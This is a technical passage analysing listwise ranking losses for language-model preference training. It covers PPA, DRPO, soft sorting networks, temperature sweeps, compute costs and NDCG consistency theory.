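The test set has 1,968 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about one point from sampling alone, and retraining would add further variation. Only removing Sinkhorn scaling has an effect clearly larger than this variation. It cuts PPA's lead over 50% almost in half and leaves the model worse than one trained by DPO on a single pair per prompt, which won 60.75% of comparisons. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to gains that contribute disproportionately. The calculation from the tied start suggests a worse problem than uneven weighting, because some of the unscaled changes have the wrong sign.

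The gain and the discount have much smaller effects. This is expected for the gain, since the labels are between 0 and 1, but more surprising for the discount. The steepest discount, 1/r², is 0.016 at rank 8, compared with 0.315 for the logarithmic discount. It therefore gives almost no weight to the bottom half of the list, yet using it lowers the win rate by less than two points.

NDCG@4 includes only the first four rows of the matrix in the sum. Zhao and colleagues found that it worked about as well on lists of eight responses as full PPA did on lists of four, which won 62.91% of comparisons judged by the pair-preference model. They conclude that list length matters more than the cutoff k. If anything, their results suggest the opposite. Going from four responses to eight brought no improvement when the loss counted only four ranks, but a gain of 1.3 points when it counted all eight.

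Zhao and colleagues point out in the 2024 version of the study that a cutoff of two on a long list is still different from a list of two. With a list of two, training always pushes one answer down, even if both are excellent. With NDCG@2 on a list of eight, two excellent answers can fill both of the ranks that count, so training mainly pushes down the other six.

### A network of soft swaps

In *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking*, Zhou, Wang and Yu (2024) propose Direct Ranking Preference Optimization (DRPO), which builds the soft matrix from a sorting network. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons between positions in a list, each followed by a swap if the two items are in the wrong order.

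The version of DRPO first posted in 2024 uses the odd-even network, which alternates between two kinds of layer. One compares positions 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, and the other compares positions 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. K layers are enough to sort any list of K items.

To make the swaps smooth, Zhou and colleagues follow work by Petersen and colleagues from 2021 and 2022. Instead of swapping or not swapping, each comparison mixes the two items. If positions j and j + 1 hold scores a and b, the new scores are

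position j: (1 − h) · a + h · b
position j + 1: h · a + (1 − h) · b

where h is close to 1 if b is much larger than a, close to 0 if it is much smaller, and one half if they are equal. With x for the difference b − a, they use

h(x) = αx + ½ when αx is between −¼ and ¼
h(x) = 1 − 1/(16αx) when αx is above ¼
h(x) = −1/(16αx) when αx is below −¼

The running example takes four layers. At α = 5, starting from the order A, B, C, D, the scores at the four positions change as follows.

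| After | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Layer 1 | 0.4875 | 0.2125 | 0.0875 | −0.2875 |
| Layer 2 | 0.4875 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.2875 |
| Layer 3 | 0.475 | 0.2125 | 0.0875 | −0.275 |
| Layer 4 | 0.475 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.275 |

In layer 1, A and B swap almost completely, with h = 0.958. The result is close to the exact order of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3. Relative to an exact swap, each comparison shifts each score toward the other by 1/(16α), or 0.0125. This shift is the same for all pairs outside the central range, however far apart their scores are.

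Each layer corresponds to a matrix made of two-by-two blocks with 1 − h on the diagonal and h off it, plus a diagonal 1 for any position not compared in that layer. Multiplying the layer matrices gives the soft permutation matrix for the whole sort. In the example, this matrix assigns 92% of first place to B and 75% of second place to A. The rows and columns of each layer matrix sum to one, and so do those of the product, so a sorting network needs no Sinkhorn scaling. NeuralSort's softmax formula by itself can overstate the gains, as Zhou and colleagues object, but the scaling in NeuralNDCG removes the problem.

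### How fast the gradient fades

The shape of h determines how much gradient remains when two scores are far apart. Its slope is α in the central range and 1/(16αx²) beyond it, so doubling a wide gap divides the slope by four, while the slope of the logistic function decays exponentially. The table compares the two functions, with the logistic function scaled to have the same slope as h at a tie.

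| Score gap, in units of 1/α | Slope of h, as share of its maximum | Slope of the logistic function |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 42% |
| 1 | 6.3% | 7.1% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 0.25% | below 0.000001% |

The logistic function has more gradient for gaps between about 0.3 and 1.1 units, and h has more for all other gaps. At five units, only h has enough gradient to give a badly misordered pair a real chance of being corrected. DPO corrects such pairs even more strongly, because its gradient grows with the size of the mistake. The drawback of h's slow decay is that it never fully separates two items. At a gap of two units, h leaves 3% of each item in the wrong place, compared with 0.03% for the logistic function.

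The network's output also depends on the order in which the program stores the list. When all scores are tied, every h is one half, but four layers of such swaps don't mix the list evenly. The responses stored in positions 1 and 2 each end up with 37.5% of first place, and those in positions 3 and 4 with 12.5% each. If the data arrive sorted from best to worst, an untrained model therefore seems to rank them partly correctly. Shuffling each list removes this bias on average. NeuralNDCG doesn't have this problem because its formula treats all columns alike.

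### Averaging labels or averaging gains

NeuralNDCG computes the gain of each response and then averages gains at each rank. Zhou and colleagues do these steps in the opposite order. They first average the labels,

ψ′_r = Σ_j P_rj ψ_j

and then take the gain of the average. Their differentiable metric, diffNDCG, is

diffNDCG = (1/ideal DCG) · Σ_r d(r) · (2^ψ′_r − 1)

With an exact permutation matrix the order of the steps makes no difference, because each rank holds a single response. With a soft one, it does. The function 2^ψ − 1 is convex, which means that its graph curves upwards and lies below the straight line between any two of its points. By Jensen's inequality, the gain of an average label can't exceed the average of the gains:

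2^(Σ_j P_rj ψ_j) − 1 ≤ Σ_j P_rj (2^ψ_j − 1)

This holds at every rank and all the discounts are positive, so diffNDCG is never higher than the value from averaging gains with the same matrix. The two are equal only if each rank contains a single response or a mixture of responses with equal labels. For the running example at α = 5, diffNDCG is 0.917, averaging gains gives 0.935, and the true NDCG is 0.941.

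The size of the bias depends on the labels. Mixing labels 0 and 1 in equal parts gives a gain of 0.414 instead of 0.5, while mixing raw grades of 2 and 5 gives 10.3 instead of 17. Zhou and colleagues keep their labels between 0 and 1, where the bias at any rank stays below 0.09. Even this small bias penalises ranks that mix good and bad responses. Compared with NeuralNDCG, the loss therefore gives the model an extra incentive to separate the scores of unequal responses, even when they are already in the right order.

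Zhou and colleagues also trained with a cross-entropy loss instead of NDCG, to make the soft matrix match the permutation matrix of the labelled order. This loss treats mistakes at the top and bottom of the list alike. They trained Qwen1.5-0.5B on dialogues with an assistant and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. Replacing cross-entropy with diffNDCG raised the win rate from 29.0% to 38.3% with the usual score and from 33.1% to 42.8% with their own new score. Both gains exceed nine points, and the reported uncertainties range from about 1.5 to 5.3 points, so the improvement is fairly convincing.

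The exact discount again seems less important. With the new score, the win rate was 42.8% with the logarithmic discount, 43.4% with 1/r, 40.5% with 1/√r and 40.4% with 1/r², each with an uncertainty of four to five points. Together with the PPA results, this suggests that the logarithm, which search engineers chose with readers in mind, has no particular advantage here.

### The Adaptive Rank Policy Score

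The usual score measures how much more probable a response has become relative to the reference model. Zhou and colleagues point out that a preferred response can have a high score and still be improbable, in which case the model will rarely write anything like it. They replace this score with the Adaptive Rank Policy Score, which starts from the average log-probability per token, as PRO does, and adds two terms:

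s_i = (1/|y_i|) · log π_θ(y_i|x) + m · q_i − b · V_q

Here q_i is the response's place in the ranking, counting from 0 for the best. The constant m is a margin, b is a weight that they set to 1, and V_q is a running average of the per-token log-probability of responses that held place q in earlier training steps. They describe q only as the ranking position, but m works as a margin only if q is the position in the labelled order.

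The term m · q_i raises the scores of lower-ranked responses. It adds zero to the best response's score and 3m to the fourth-best's, so the best must lead by 3m per token just to tie with the fourth-best in the network. The required lead grows with the difference in rank. The term is used only in the loss, not when the trained model generates text.

The running average changes slowly, keeping 99.99% of its old value at each update if the paper's default of 0.9999 refers to this rate. Because the average is subtracted, a response scores well when it is more probable than responses at its rank have usually been. If training has already made the best responses more probable, V_0 rises, and the best response to a later prompt needs a higher probability to get the same score. The term roughly replaces the reference model, using one number per rank instead of a log-probability for each response.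 But it is a much cruder baseline, because a response about an unusual subject may have a low probability under any model, and the reference model would account for this while an average over all prompts can't.

DRPO outperformed other methods in tests by Zhou and colleagues, but its lead can't be attributed to its sorting network or diffNDCG alone, because its new score also differs from the usual one in many ways.

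### Running costs

Soft sorting is much slower than taking differences between scores. Zhao and colleagues timed both on 10,000 lists of eight. PPA took 368.5 seconds, and DPO's pairwise comparison took 7.4 seconds. The ratio of about 50 matches the 50 rounds of Sinkhorn scaling, since each round updates all K² entries of the matrix.

This barely affects training time. Qwen2-0.5B took 7 hours 23 minutes with PPA and 7 hours 14 minutes with DPO on lists of eight. Sorting the roughly 60,000 training lists at 36.9 milliseconds each takes 37 minutes, or about 9 minutes when split across four graphics cards. With Mistral-7B, PPA was the fastest method on lists of eight, taking 11 hours 39 minutes, compared with 12 hours 38 minutes for DPO on all pairs. PPA does more work per list, so this difference must come from the random fluctuations in timing that Zhao and colleagues warn about.

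Sorting networks also take little compute for lists of eight responses. The odd-even network sorts them with 28 comparisons, the same as the number of pairs. Zhou and colleagues measured the average time to compute the loss with Qwen1.5-0.5B on 256 samples.

| Method | Time (seconds) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSort | 0.254 | 24.0 |
| DRPO, bitonic network | 0.256 | 23.4 |
| DRPO, odd-even network | 0.264 | 23.4 |
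| Single softmax (ListNet) | 0.264 | 21.1 |
| PRO | 0.281 | 24.6 |
| LiPO-λ | 0.327 | 24.1 |

The bitonic network arranges its comparisons in fewer layers. Its work grows as K·log²K rather than K², which would matter for lists of hundreds of documents but makes little difference for eight responses.

Training time depends mainly on the number of responses, because the language model has to compute a probability for each one, whatever the loss. Training Mistral-7B with DPO on two responses per prompt took 3 hours 28 minutes, less than a third of the time training took with any of the losses on eight.

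## Plateaus, spikes and the choice of temperature

Smoothing gives NDCG a gradient, but the amount of smoothing matters. Too little leaves the loss flat almost everywhere and very steep in a few places, while too much produces a loss that barely resembles NDCG. The effect also depends on how far training has already separated the scores, so it helps to compare the losses on a tied list, a list in reverse order and a list in the right order. The figures for these comparisons are calculated from the formulas, not measured in training runs.

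### The first step

With the usual score, every response starts with a score of zero. The table shows how strongly training pushes each response's score up or down in the running example, where the labels are 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.

| Loss | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs (DPO), summed | +1.500 | +0.500 | −0.500 | −1.500 |
| ListMLE | +0.750 | +0.417 | −0.083 | −1.083 |
| LiPO-λ, ties in random order | +0.297 | +0.138 | −0.120 | −0.316 |
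| ApproxNDCG, α = 25 | +0.940 | +0.438 | −0.379 | −0.999 |
| NeuralNDCG, τ = 1 | +0.137 | +0.064 | −0.055 | −0.146 |

The first two rows depend only on the order of the labels. When the scores are tied, each pair in the DPO loss pushes the better response up by 0.5 and the worse one down by 0.5. A is better in three pairs, so its total is 1.5. B is better in two and worse in one, so its total is 0.5. In ListMLE, each remaining response's share is 1/4 at the first step, 1/3 at the second and 1/2 at the third. B is ranked second, so its push is 1 − 1/4 − 1/3, or 0.417.

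The other three rows are multiples of one another. Each push is proportional to the response's gain minus the average gain of the list, which is 0.515 here. This follows from the symmetry of a tie. All three losses give pushes that are linear in the gains, and when the scores are equal, only the gains distinguish the responses. The push on response j must therefore have the form

a · g_j + b · (sum of the other gains)

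with the same a and b for every response. Adding a constant to all the scores changes nothing, so the pushes must sum to zero, which requires b = −a/(K − 1). Substituting this gives

push on j = a · K/(K − 1) · (g_j − mean gain)

The temperature and the steepness affect only the constant in front, which is 1.939 for ApproxNDCG at α = 25 and 0.283 for NeuralNDCG at τ = 1. This difference matters little in practice because Zhao and colleagues trained with the AdamW optimiser, which divides each update by a running measure of the gradient's size, so a constant factor largely cancels. PPA and ApproxNDCG therefore train the model almost identically on the first step.

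In these three losses, the value of a label can determine whether a score is raised or lowered. If C had a label of 0.75 instead of 0.4, its gain would be above the average, and all three would raise its score. All-pairs DPO and ListMLE would still lower it, because C would still be third.

### Lists far from a tie

Suppose training has pulled the four scores apart to 3, 2, 1 and 0. At β = 0.1, neighbouring responses differ by 10 in log-ratio, which in responses of 200 tokens takes a change of about 5% in each token's relative probability. The next table gives the overall size of the pushes (the square root of the sum of their squares) as a share of their size at the tie. In the reversed list, the worst response has the highest score.

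| Loss | Reversed order | Tie | Correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs (DPO) | 171% | 100% | 29% |
| ListMLE | 175% | 100% | 39% |
| LiPO-λ | 260% | 100% | 25% |
| NeuralNDCG, τ = 1 | 9% | 100% | 7% |
| ApproxNDCG, α = 25 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The first three losses give the largest gradients on the list that most needs correcting. The two smoothed metrics give similarly small gradients on a completely wrong list and a completely right one, since both lie on a plateau. On the completely wrong list, NeuralNDCG gives the best response, ranked last, a gradient only 2% as large as at the tie. The figure for the worst response, ranked first, is higher, at 11%, because the discount is steepest at the top.

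The same thing happens with a single pair. If the better response trails by 3 in score, DPO's gradient is at 95% of its maximum and NeuralNDCG's is at 18% of its own. LiPO-λ aims at NDCG without this problem because it uses the metric only to weight a pairwise loss that still grows with the size of the mistake.

Fading is useful on a correctly ordered list because it stops the model from moving further from the reference model for no gain in rank. On a reversed list, it limits the damage if the labels are wrong. With the usual score, no list starts out reversed, so a list can become reversed only through updates from other prompts. With methods that score responses by average log-probability, such as PRO and DRPO, lists can start out reversed because their initial order depends on the model's probabilities. The slow decay of DRPO's swap function is useful for that reason.

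The log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so the same change per token produces a larger gap between long responses than between short ones. At a single temperature, the sort is therefore sharper for long responses, and pairs of long responses reach the plateau sooner.

### Spikes at one end, flatness at the other

Zhao and colleagues plot the loss and its gradient for their list of five responses as the best response's score moves past the fixed scores of the others (0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2). At low τ, the gradient is "highly spiky and discontinuous". Higher values make it smoother, but at τ = 10 the curve is too flat and far from the true metric.

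For this list, the true NDCG climbs from 0.873 to 1 in four steps as the moving score passes the others. At τ = 0.01, NeuralNDCG has a slope of 1.24 where the moving score passes 0.8, but only about 0.0004 halfway between 0.6 and 0.8. The gradient is therefore more than 3,000 times as large at the step as on the plateau before it. At τ = 10, moving the score from 0 to 1 raises NeuralNDCG only from about 0.84 to 0.85, and both values are below the true metric's minimum of 0.873.

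The spikes are also narrow. For a pair well separated from the rest of the list, the gradient drops to a tenth of its peak when the score gap reaches about 3.6τ. At τ = 0.01 and β = 0.1, that is a log-ratio difference of 0.36, or a factor of 1.4 in relative probability. At any moment, only the few pairs this close contribute much to the update, and even badly misordered pairs contribute almost nothing if their gap is larger.

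### What the sweeps found

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B at various temperatures and found that the model tended to get worse as NeuralNDCG approximated the true metric more closely. They plot these results without giving the numbers, but they report equivalent ones from their tests of β. PPA's loss depends on β and τ only through their ratio, so changing β with τ fixed at 1 is the same experiment as changing τ with β fixed. The win rates (%) are against the model before preference training.

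| β, with τ = 1 | Equivalent τ at β = 0.1 | Pair-preference model | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 59.58 | 55.46 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 63.92 | 60.09 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 64.25 | 61.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 58.41 | 57.65 |

Temperatures in the middle of the range give the best results. Making the sort five times sharper lowers the score from the pair-preference model by almost six points, and making it ten times blurrier lowers it by almost five. Between the equivalents of τ = 1 and τ = 2, differences in that score are within sampling error.

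For ApproxNDCG, the product αβ has the same role, and a higher product means a closer approximation.

| αβ | Equivalent α at β = 0.1 | Pair-preference model | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 55.56 | 50.76 |
| 1.25 | 12.5 | 58.66 | 54.34 |
| 2.5 | 25 | 61.46 | 58.59 |
| 5 | 50 | 60.04 | 57.27 |
| 12.5 | 125 | 58.71 | 57.39 |
| 25 | 250 | 56.61 | 56.00 |

The win rate again peaks in the middle. At the ends, it is five to six points lower according to the pair-preference model and about three to eight points lower according to ArmoRM. Zhao and colleagues conclude that ApproxNDCG works best only once its accuracy reaches a certain threshold. This holds in the lower half of the table, but beyond αβ = 2.5 greater accuracy makes the model worse here too.

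The best β for the small model, 0.1, was not the best for the larger Mistral-7B. As measured by the pair-preference model, lowering β to 0.05 raised PPA's win rate from 83.1% to 85.0% and ApproxNDCG's from 76.1% to 82.0%, but lowering it further to 0.01 cut PPA's to 73.2%. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo is the judge, PPA's win rates at β = 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 were 81.1%, 87.5% and 84.5%, so even 0.01 did better than 0.1.

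### Why a closer approximation might hurt

Zhao and colleagues offer two reasons. First, a closer approximation has more plateaus, where the gradient vanishes and the model stops learning. Second, many lists contain several good responses with similar labels, and forcing them into the metric's steps can make good responses less probable.

The second reason holds even though NDCG barely changes when two responses with similar labels swap places, because a low temperature concentrates even that small step into a spike in the gradient. For example, one list might have two responses with labels of 0.80 and 0.79 and tied scores, and another might have two with labels of 1 and 0, where the better response trails by 10 in log-ratio. At β = 0.1 and τ = 1, the gradient is nearly 80 times as large for the list with the serious mistake. At τ = 0.1, it is about 55 times as large for the list with nearly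 equal labels. Small label differences dominate the gradient when larger mistakes are on a plateau, so the two reasons are closely connected.

It is less clear that this explains the measured decline, because losses that don't approximate NDCG also got worse when β rose from 0.1 to 0.5. All-pairs DPO fell from 63.82% to 56.12% and ListMLE from 63.03% to 56.05%. Both drops were larger than PPA's, even though neither loss has a plateau under misordered pairs.

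Like PPA's, the gradients of these losses fade once a pair is in the right order, and a higher β makes them fade sooner. When the better response leads by 6 in log-ratio, DPO's gradient is still at 35% of its maximum at β = 0.1, but at only 5% at β = 0.5. A model trained at high β therefore stops changing after moving only a little from the reference model. This could explain much of PPA's decline even without spikes or misordered plateaus. The spikes may matter more at temperatures below the equivalent of 0.2, which the tests of β don't cover.

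### Ranking or reward weighting?

A different explanation for PPA's success is that it mostly weights responses by reward instead of maximising NDCG. When the responses' scores are tied, PPA raises or lowers each score in proportion to the response's gain minus the average gain. Policy-gradient methods in reinforcement learning do much the same when they use the average reward as a baseline, although they usually train on answers the model has just written. If τ = 1 and β = 0.1 keep the soft sort close to its behaviour at a tie, PPA might amount to reward weighting.

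How close it stays depends on how far the log-ratios spread. When the scores are evenly spaced with a gap of δ, the NeuralSort formula simplifies. The share of rank i that goes to the response actually ranked j is proportional to

exp(−δ(i − j)²/τ)

In a tied list of eight, each response has a 12.5% share of first place. At PPA's settings and before Sinkhorn scaling, the top response's share is about 15% if neighbouring responses are 0.1 apart in log-ratio, 30% if they are 1 apart and 72% if they are 10 apart. The tie therefore describes only the early part of training well. Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski show similar blurring in a list of six search results with scores between 0.01 and 0.65. At τ = 1, the soft sort turns labels that should be 4, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 into about 3.4, 3.0, 2.5, 2.0, 1.6 and 1.3.

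The direction of the gradient does little to settle the question. In the running example, where the log-ratios span 8, the cosine similarity with pure reward weighting is 0.93 for NeuralNDCG's pushes, 0.96 for all-pairs DPO's and 0.98 for ListMLE's (identical directions would give 1). Any loss that raises good responses and lowers bad ones will resemble reward weighting, so the resemblance can't explain why PPA would do better than the others.

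The sweep is a better test. Lowering β/τ makes PPA more like pure reward weighting for the same log-ratios, so if reward weighting were the useful part, the win rate should not fall. It falls from 64.25% to 59.58%. Comparing PPA at β = 0.01 with ApproxNDCG at αβ = 0.25 supports the same conclusion. Their first steps have the same direction, but the trained models' win rates differ by four points. At least one model must have moved well away from the tie, and its training there affected the result.

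The drop probably occurs because pure reward weighting has no natural stopping point. It keeps raising responses with above-average gains and lowering the rest at the same rate, however far the model has already moved. With a moderate temperature, the update to each response shrinks as the scores in the list move apart. If this explanation is right, the first steps of PPA are reward weighting, and the smoothed metric contributes mainly by setting the stopping point. The evidence for this stopping effect is indirect, since it comes from a sweep and not from an experiment that adds a similar limit to reward weighting.

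A method called LIRE comes close to that experiment. Zhao and colleagues describe it as multiplying each response's softmax share by its reward and adding up the results. If p_i is the share and R_i the reward, the push on response i is p_i · (R_i − Σ_j p_j R_j), which at a tie is again reward minus average reward. The push also fades as one response's share approaches 1. Zhao and colleagues discuss LIRE but leave it out of their comparisons. Testing it on their lists would show how much the soft sort adds.

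### Noise and bounded scores

Search researchers have tried several ways to make smoothed metrics easier to train, including adding Gumbel noise to the scores. The noise helped ApproxNDCG considerably in experiments by Bruch and colleagues, but Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski got similar results with and without it for NeuralNDCG.

A calculation for two responses suggests why. If the noise has scale τ, the better response comes first with probability σ((s_1 − s_2)/τ), which equals the share of first place that NeuralNDCG gives it at temperature τ. Averaging the true NDCG over the noise therefore gives the same loss as the soft sort at that temperature. Noise on this scale also doesn't remove the plateau for a badly misordered pair, because a better response that trails by many times τ almost never comes first in the random draws.

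Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski also found that NeuralNDCG worked poorly unless they passed the ranker's output through tanh, which keeps every score between −1 and 1. With τ = 1, no two scores can then be so far apart that the sort gives the pair no gradient. Tanh flattens near its limits, however, so it replaces one plateau with a milder one. They tested temperatures and steepness values from 0.01 to 100, and none beat 1 for either NeuralNDCG or ApproxNDCG, though they tuned both on the test set. A language model's log-ratios have no such bounds. PPA uses them without a cap or noise, so its results provide no evidence about either remedy for language models.

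Ustimenko and Prokhorenkova (2020) study noise on the scores more formally in *StochasticRank* and point out that smoothing can change which model is best if the ranker produces exact ties. Decision trees often produce ties because they give the same score to documents that end up in the same leaves. The paper defines the metric so that tied documents count in the worst order, with the less relevant one first. Noise breaks ties at random, so the smoothed metric scores tied lists higher than the original metric does, even when the noise is vanishingly small. In the running example, a complete tie would score 0.616 under the worst-order rule and 0.811 under the smoothed metric.

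They correct this bias with smoothing that depends on the relevance labels, and they derive a low-variance estimate of the gradient. To escape local optima, they train with Stochastic Gradient Langevin Boosting, a version of tree boosting that adds noise to the training itself and converges to the global optimum even for non-convex losses. They report better results than existing methods on several search datasets, and the method is part of the CatBoost library.

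Little of this transfers directly to language models. Once preference training has begun, exact ties between different responses are rare, so the bias hardly matters. The convergence guarantee assumes that the scores are linear in the parameters, which holds for a fixed set of possible trees but not for a neural network. Local optima remain a problem because the dip in ApproxNDCG occurs regardless of which model produces the scores.

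Ustimenko and Prokhorenkova regard the Gumbel noise that Bruch and colleagues use as regularisation, because adding noise to a convex loss produces a convex upper bound on that loss rather than on the metric. That argument doesn't cover ApproxNDCG, which isn't convex and gained the most from the noise.

### Sampling whole rankings

Another approach leaves NDCG exactly as it is and makes the ranking random. The Plackett–Luce model turns the scores into a probability for every order, and training can maximise the expected NDCG over those orders. The gradient is

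average over sampled orders of [ (NDCG of the order − baseline) · gradient of log P(order) ]

The gradient of log P is the gradient of the ListMLE log-likelihood, with the sampled order in place of the labelled one. Training raises the probability of orders that score above the baseline and lowers the probability of those that score below it. This is a policy gradient over rankings, so NDCG does not need to be smooth.

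Estimates of this kind are usually noisy, but reducing the noise takes less computation here than in ordinary reinforcement learning. The model has already computed the probabilities of its eight responses, so drawing another thousand orders requires only sorting and arithmetic. Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers requires generating a new answer for each extra sample.

Sampling whole rankings would give an unbiased gradient for a randomised version of NDCG, but it would not remove the plateau or give stronger corrections for large mistakes. If the scores put a list in the wrong order by a wide margin, nearly every sample has that same wrong order, so there is rarely a better order to reinforce. With two responses, the expected NDCG is again the same function as NeuralNDCG at τ = 1. At a tie, the symmetry argument also applies, so the first step is still gain minus average gain.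 None of the language-model losses that use NDCG directly (ApproxNDCG, PPA and DRPO) involves this sampling.

### Changing the temperature during training

Annealing starts with a high temperature τ, which gives distant pairs a useful gradient, and lowers it as the ranking improves. This is a natural response when a temperature sweep shows poor results at both extremes. It cannot make a difference at the start, because τ changes only the size of the first step, not its direction.

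PPA's soft sort also sharpens without any schedule, because training spreads the log-ratios and brings it closer to a true sort even though τ stays at 1. Lowering τ as well would speed this up and could bring on the plateaus early. If PPA's models do benefit from moderate smoothing throughout training, raising τ as the scores spread might work better. Zhao and colleagues keep τ fixed, so their experiments can't show which schedule is better.

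The steepness α can also be learned. *LearnDCG* (Saliminabi et al., 2026) trains three of ApproxNDCG's constants along with the search ranker: α, the base of the exponential gain (normally 2) and the base of the logarithm in the discount. In tests on four search datasets with four kinds of neural ranker, learning the constants gave a higher NDCG@10 than fixing them in all 16 comparisons, by 2.0 to 7.9 points. The largest gains were on WEB10K, a web-search dataset with five grades of relevance.

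The base of the logarithm, one of the three constants, can't have contributed to this, at least in the loss as written. Changing the base multiplies every discount by the same number. NDCG divides by an ideal DCG computed with the same discounts, so the number cancels and the gradient with respect to the base is zero. Saliminabi and colleagues nevertheless show the learned base settling at different values, from about 1.80 to 2.15, on the five splits of WEB10K, and take this as evidence that no single discount suits all data. Either their program differs from the formula or something other than the loss changed the base.

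The gains must then come from α, the gain base or some other difference between the programs. Saliminabi and colleagues don't state which α the fixed version used, and a poor choice could explain much of the gains. They also report two different results for the fixed loss on WEB10K with the same ranker, 37.64 and 27.64. The corresponding figures match on the other three datasets, so one of these is probably a misprint.

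If α is trainable, the loss can also fall without any improvement in the ranking. In the running example, raising α from 1 to 25 lifts ApproxNDCG from 0.730 to 0.934 while all four scores stay the same. Training could therefore drive α upwards until the gradients vanish. This evidently didn't ruin the search rankers, which were evaluated with ordinary NDCG rather than the approximation with a learned α. With a language model, learning α would amount to learning β, because only their product matters. Large values of this product made the model worse in the sweep, so a learned α would probably need an upper limit or a separate validation set.

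NeuralLoss, an earlier learned surrogate from 2025, replaces the whole formula with a neural network trained in advance to predict the metric from scores and labels. In experiments by Saliminabi and colleagues, it reached an NDCG@5 of 72.25 on the small MQ2008 dataset, second only to LearnDCG's 75.13. On WEB10K it scored 22.83, against 43.32 for LearnDCG and 39.13 for NeuralNDCG. They attribute the low score to its artificial training data, in which all grades are equally common, whereas highly relevant documents are rare in real searches. Response lists graded by a reward model would present the same difficulty if their labels clustered in a narrow range. A network that predicted NDCG very accurately would also reproduce its plateaus. Both learned losses were tested only on search data in this work, while the temperature sweeps of Zhao and colleagues and the slowly fading swaps of DRPO come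 from experiments on language models.

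## What theory guarantees about the approximations

Theorists study whether a surrogate loss is consistent with NDCG, meaning that a model that minimised the loss perfectly would also have the best possible NDCG. This question is more general than which settings work on one dataset, which a temperature sweep can show.

The definition assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to produce any scores. Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari stated it in *On the (Non-)existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking* (2012) as follows: whenever the expected loss of a sequence of models approaches its lowest possible value, the expected metric must approach its best value too, whatever the distribution of the data. An equivalent condition, calibration, requires that for each prompt, scores that nearly minimise the expected loss also nearly maximise the expected metric.

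If every response has one fixed label, minimising the all-pairs loss, ListMLE or LiPO-λ puts the responses in label order, which also maximises NDCG. These losses can differ in consistency only when the same response could have received different labels.

### When graders disagree

Suppose 60% of graders find response E slightly better than response F, while the other 40% find E worthless and F excellent. For each group, the table shows each response's gain divided by the ideal DCG for that group's labels.

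| Graders | Label of E | Label of F | Normalised gain of E | Normalised gain of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.664 | 0.533 |
| 40% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | | 0.398 | 0.720 |

The expected NDCG of an order is the sum of each response's discount times its average normalised gain. Sorting responses by that average, highest first, therefore maximises expected NDCG. This puts F first and gives an expected NDCG of 0.971, compared with 0.852 for the opposite order.

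DPO and ListMLE rank E first. For two responses, their expected loss is lowest when s_E − s_F = log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405, and more data only brings the learned scores closer to that difference. This is appropriate if the aim is to follow the majority, but a fault if the aim is to also account for how strongly each grader feels, as NDCG does.

*On NDCG Consistency of Listwise Ranking Methods* (Ravikumar, Tewari and Yang, 2011) found that several common surrogates are inconsistent with NDCG and showed how to repair them. *An Alternative Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank* (Bruch, 2019) summarises the condition for consistency as dividing each list's loss by its ideal DCG.

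The single-softmax loss shows how this works. In the original ListNet, the target is a softmax of the labels. If 60% of graders give two responses the grades 1 and 0, and 40% give them 0 and 2, the average targets are 0.486 and 0.514, so ListNet ranks the second response first. The average normalised gains are 0.6 and 0.4, so NDCG favours the first. Replacing the target with the normalised gain gives

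L = −Σ_i (g_i / ideal DCG) · log p_i

where p_i is the response's softmax share. The expected loss is lowest when the shares are proportional to the average normalised gains, which is the order that maximises expected NDCG. The targets no longer have to add up to one, and this is what makes the repair work. Forcing them to would change the relative weight of different graders' lists.

Ravikumar and colleagues also bounded the shortfall in NDCG in terms of the shortfall in the surrogate, and the bounds are tighter when the labels contain little noise. In their experiments on real datasets, making listwise methods consistent improved their rankings, and a new loss suggested by the theory did better still.

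The smoothed metrics are also consistent at any fixed temperature or steepness. ApproxNDCG and NeuralNDCG (with complete Sinkhorn scaling) are both linear in the normalised gains, so averaging over graders replaces each gain with its average. Neither can exceed the expected NDCG of the best order, and they approach it only as the scores spread out in that order. But consistency concerns the lowest value of a loss, not whether gradient descent reaches it, so a loss with plateaus can still be consistent.

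Bruch argues that the problem disappears in datasets where queries don't repeat, because each query then has only one set of labels. This holds when the grades come from a reward model that always gives the same response the same grade. It is less convincing for human grades, because one labeler's ranking leaves it uncertain how another would rank the same responses, and the InstructGPT labelers disagreed about a quarter of the time.

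### Metrics that no convex loss can match

A convex loss is attractive for training because any local minimum in the scores is also a global minimum. Calauzènes and colleagues proved that no convex loss is calibrated for any of three other ranking metrics: the search metrics average precision and expected reciprocal rank, and pairwise disagreement, which is the number of labelled pairs in the wrong order.

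Calauzènes and colleagues use an example with three responses to show that a loss calibrated for pairwise disagreement can't be convex. Suppose 25% of graders rank the responses 1, 2, 3, and the other 75% say only that 3 is better than 1. Two orders tie for best, 2, 3, 1 and 3, 1, 2, each with an average of 0.5 wrong pairs. They show that a calibrated loss must come arbitrarily close to its minimum with scores for either order. If the loss were convex, the same would be true of any weighted average of the two sets of scores. Response 2 is ahead of response 1 in the first order and behind it in the second, so some weighted average gives them equal scores. Breaking that tie each way produces two orders that differ only by a swap of 1 and 2, and both would have to be among the best. This is a contradiction, because the only two best orders also differ in where they place 3.

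This result does not apply to NDCG. Calauzènes and colleagues point out that sorting by expected gain gives the best order for DCG, and the same argument works for NDCG once the gains are normalised. The repaired softmax loss is both convex and consistent. In this narrow sense, NDCG is easier to optimise than the count of wrong pairs, even though pairwise losses look simpler.

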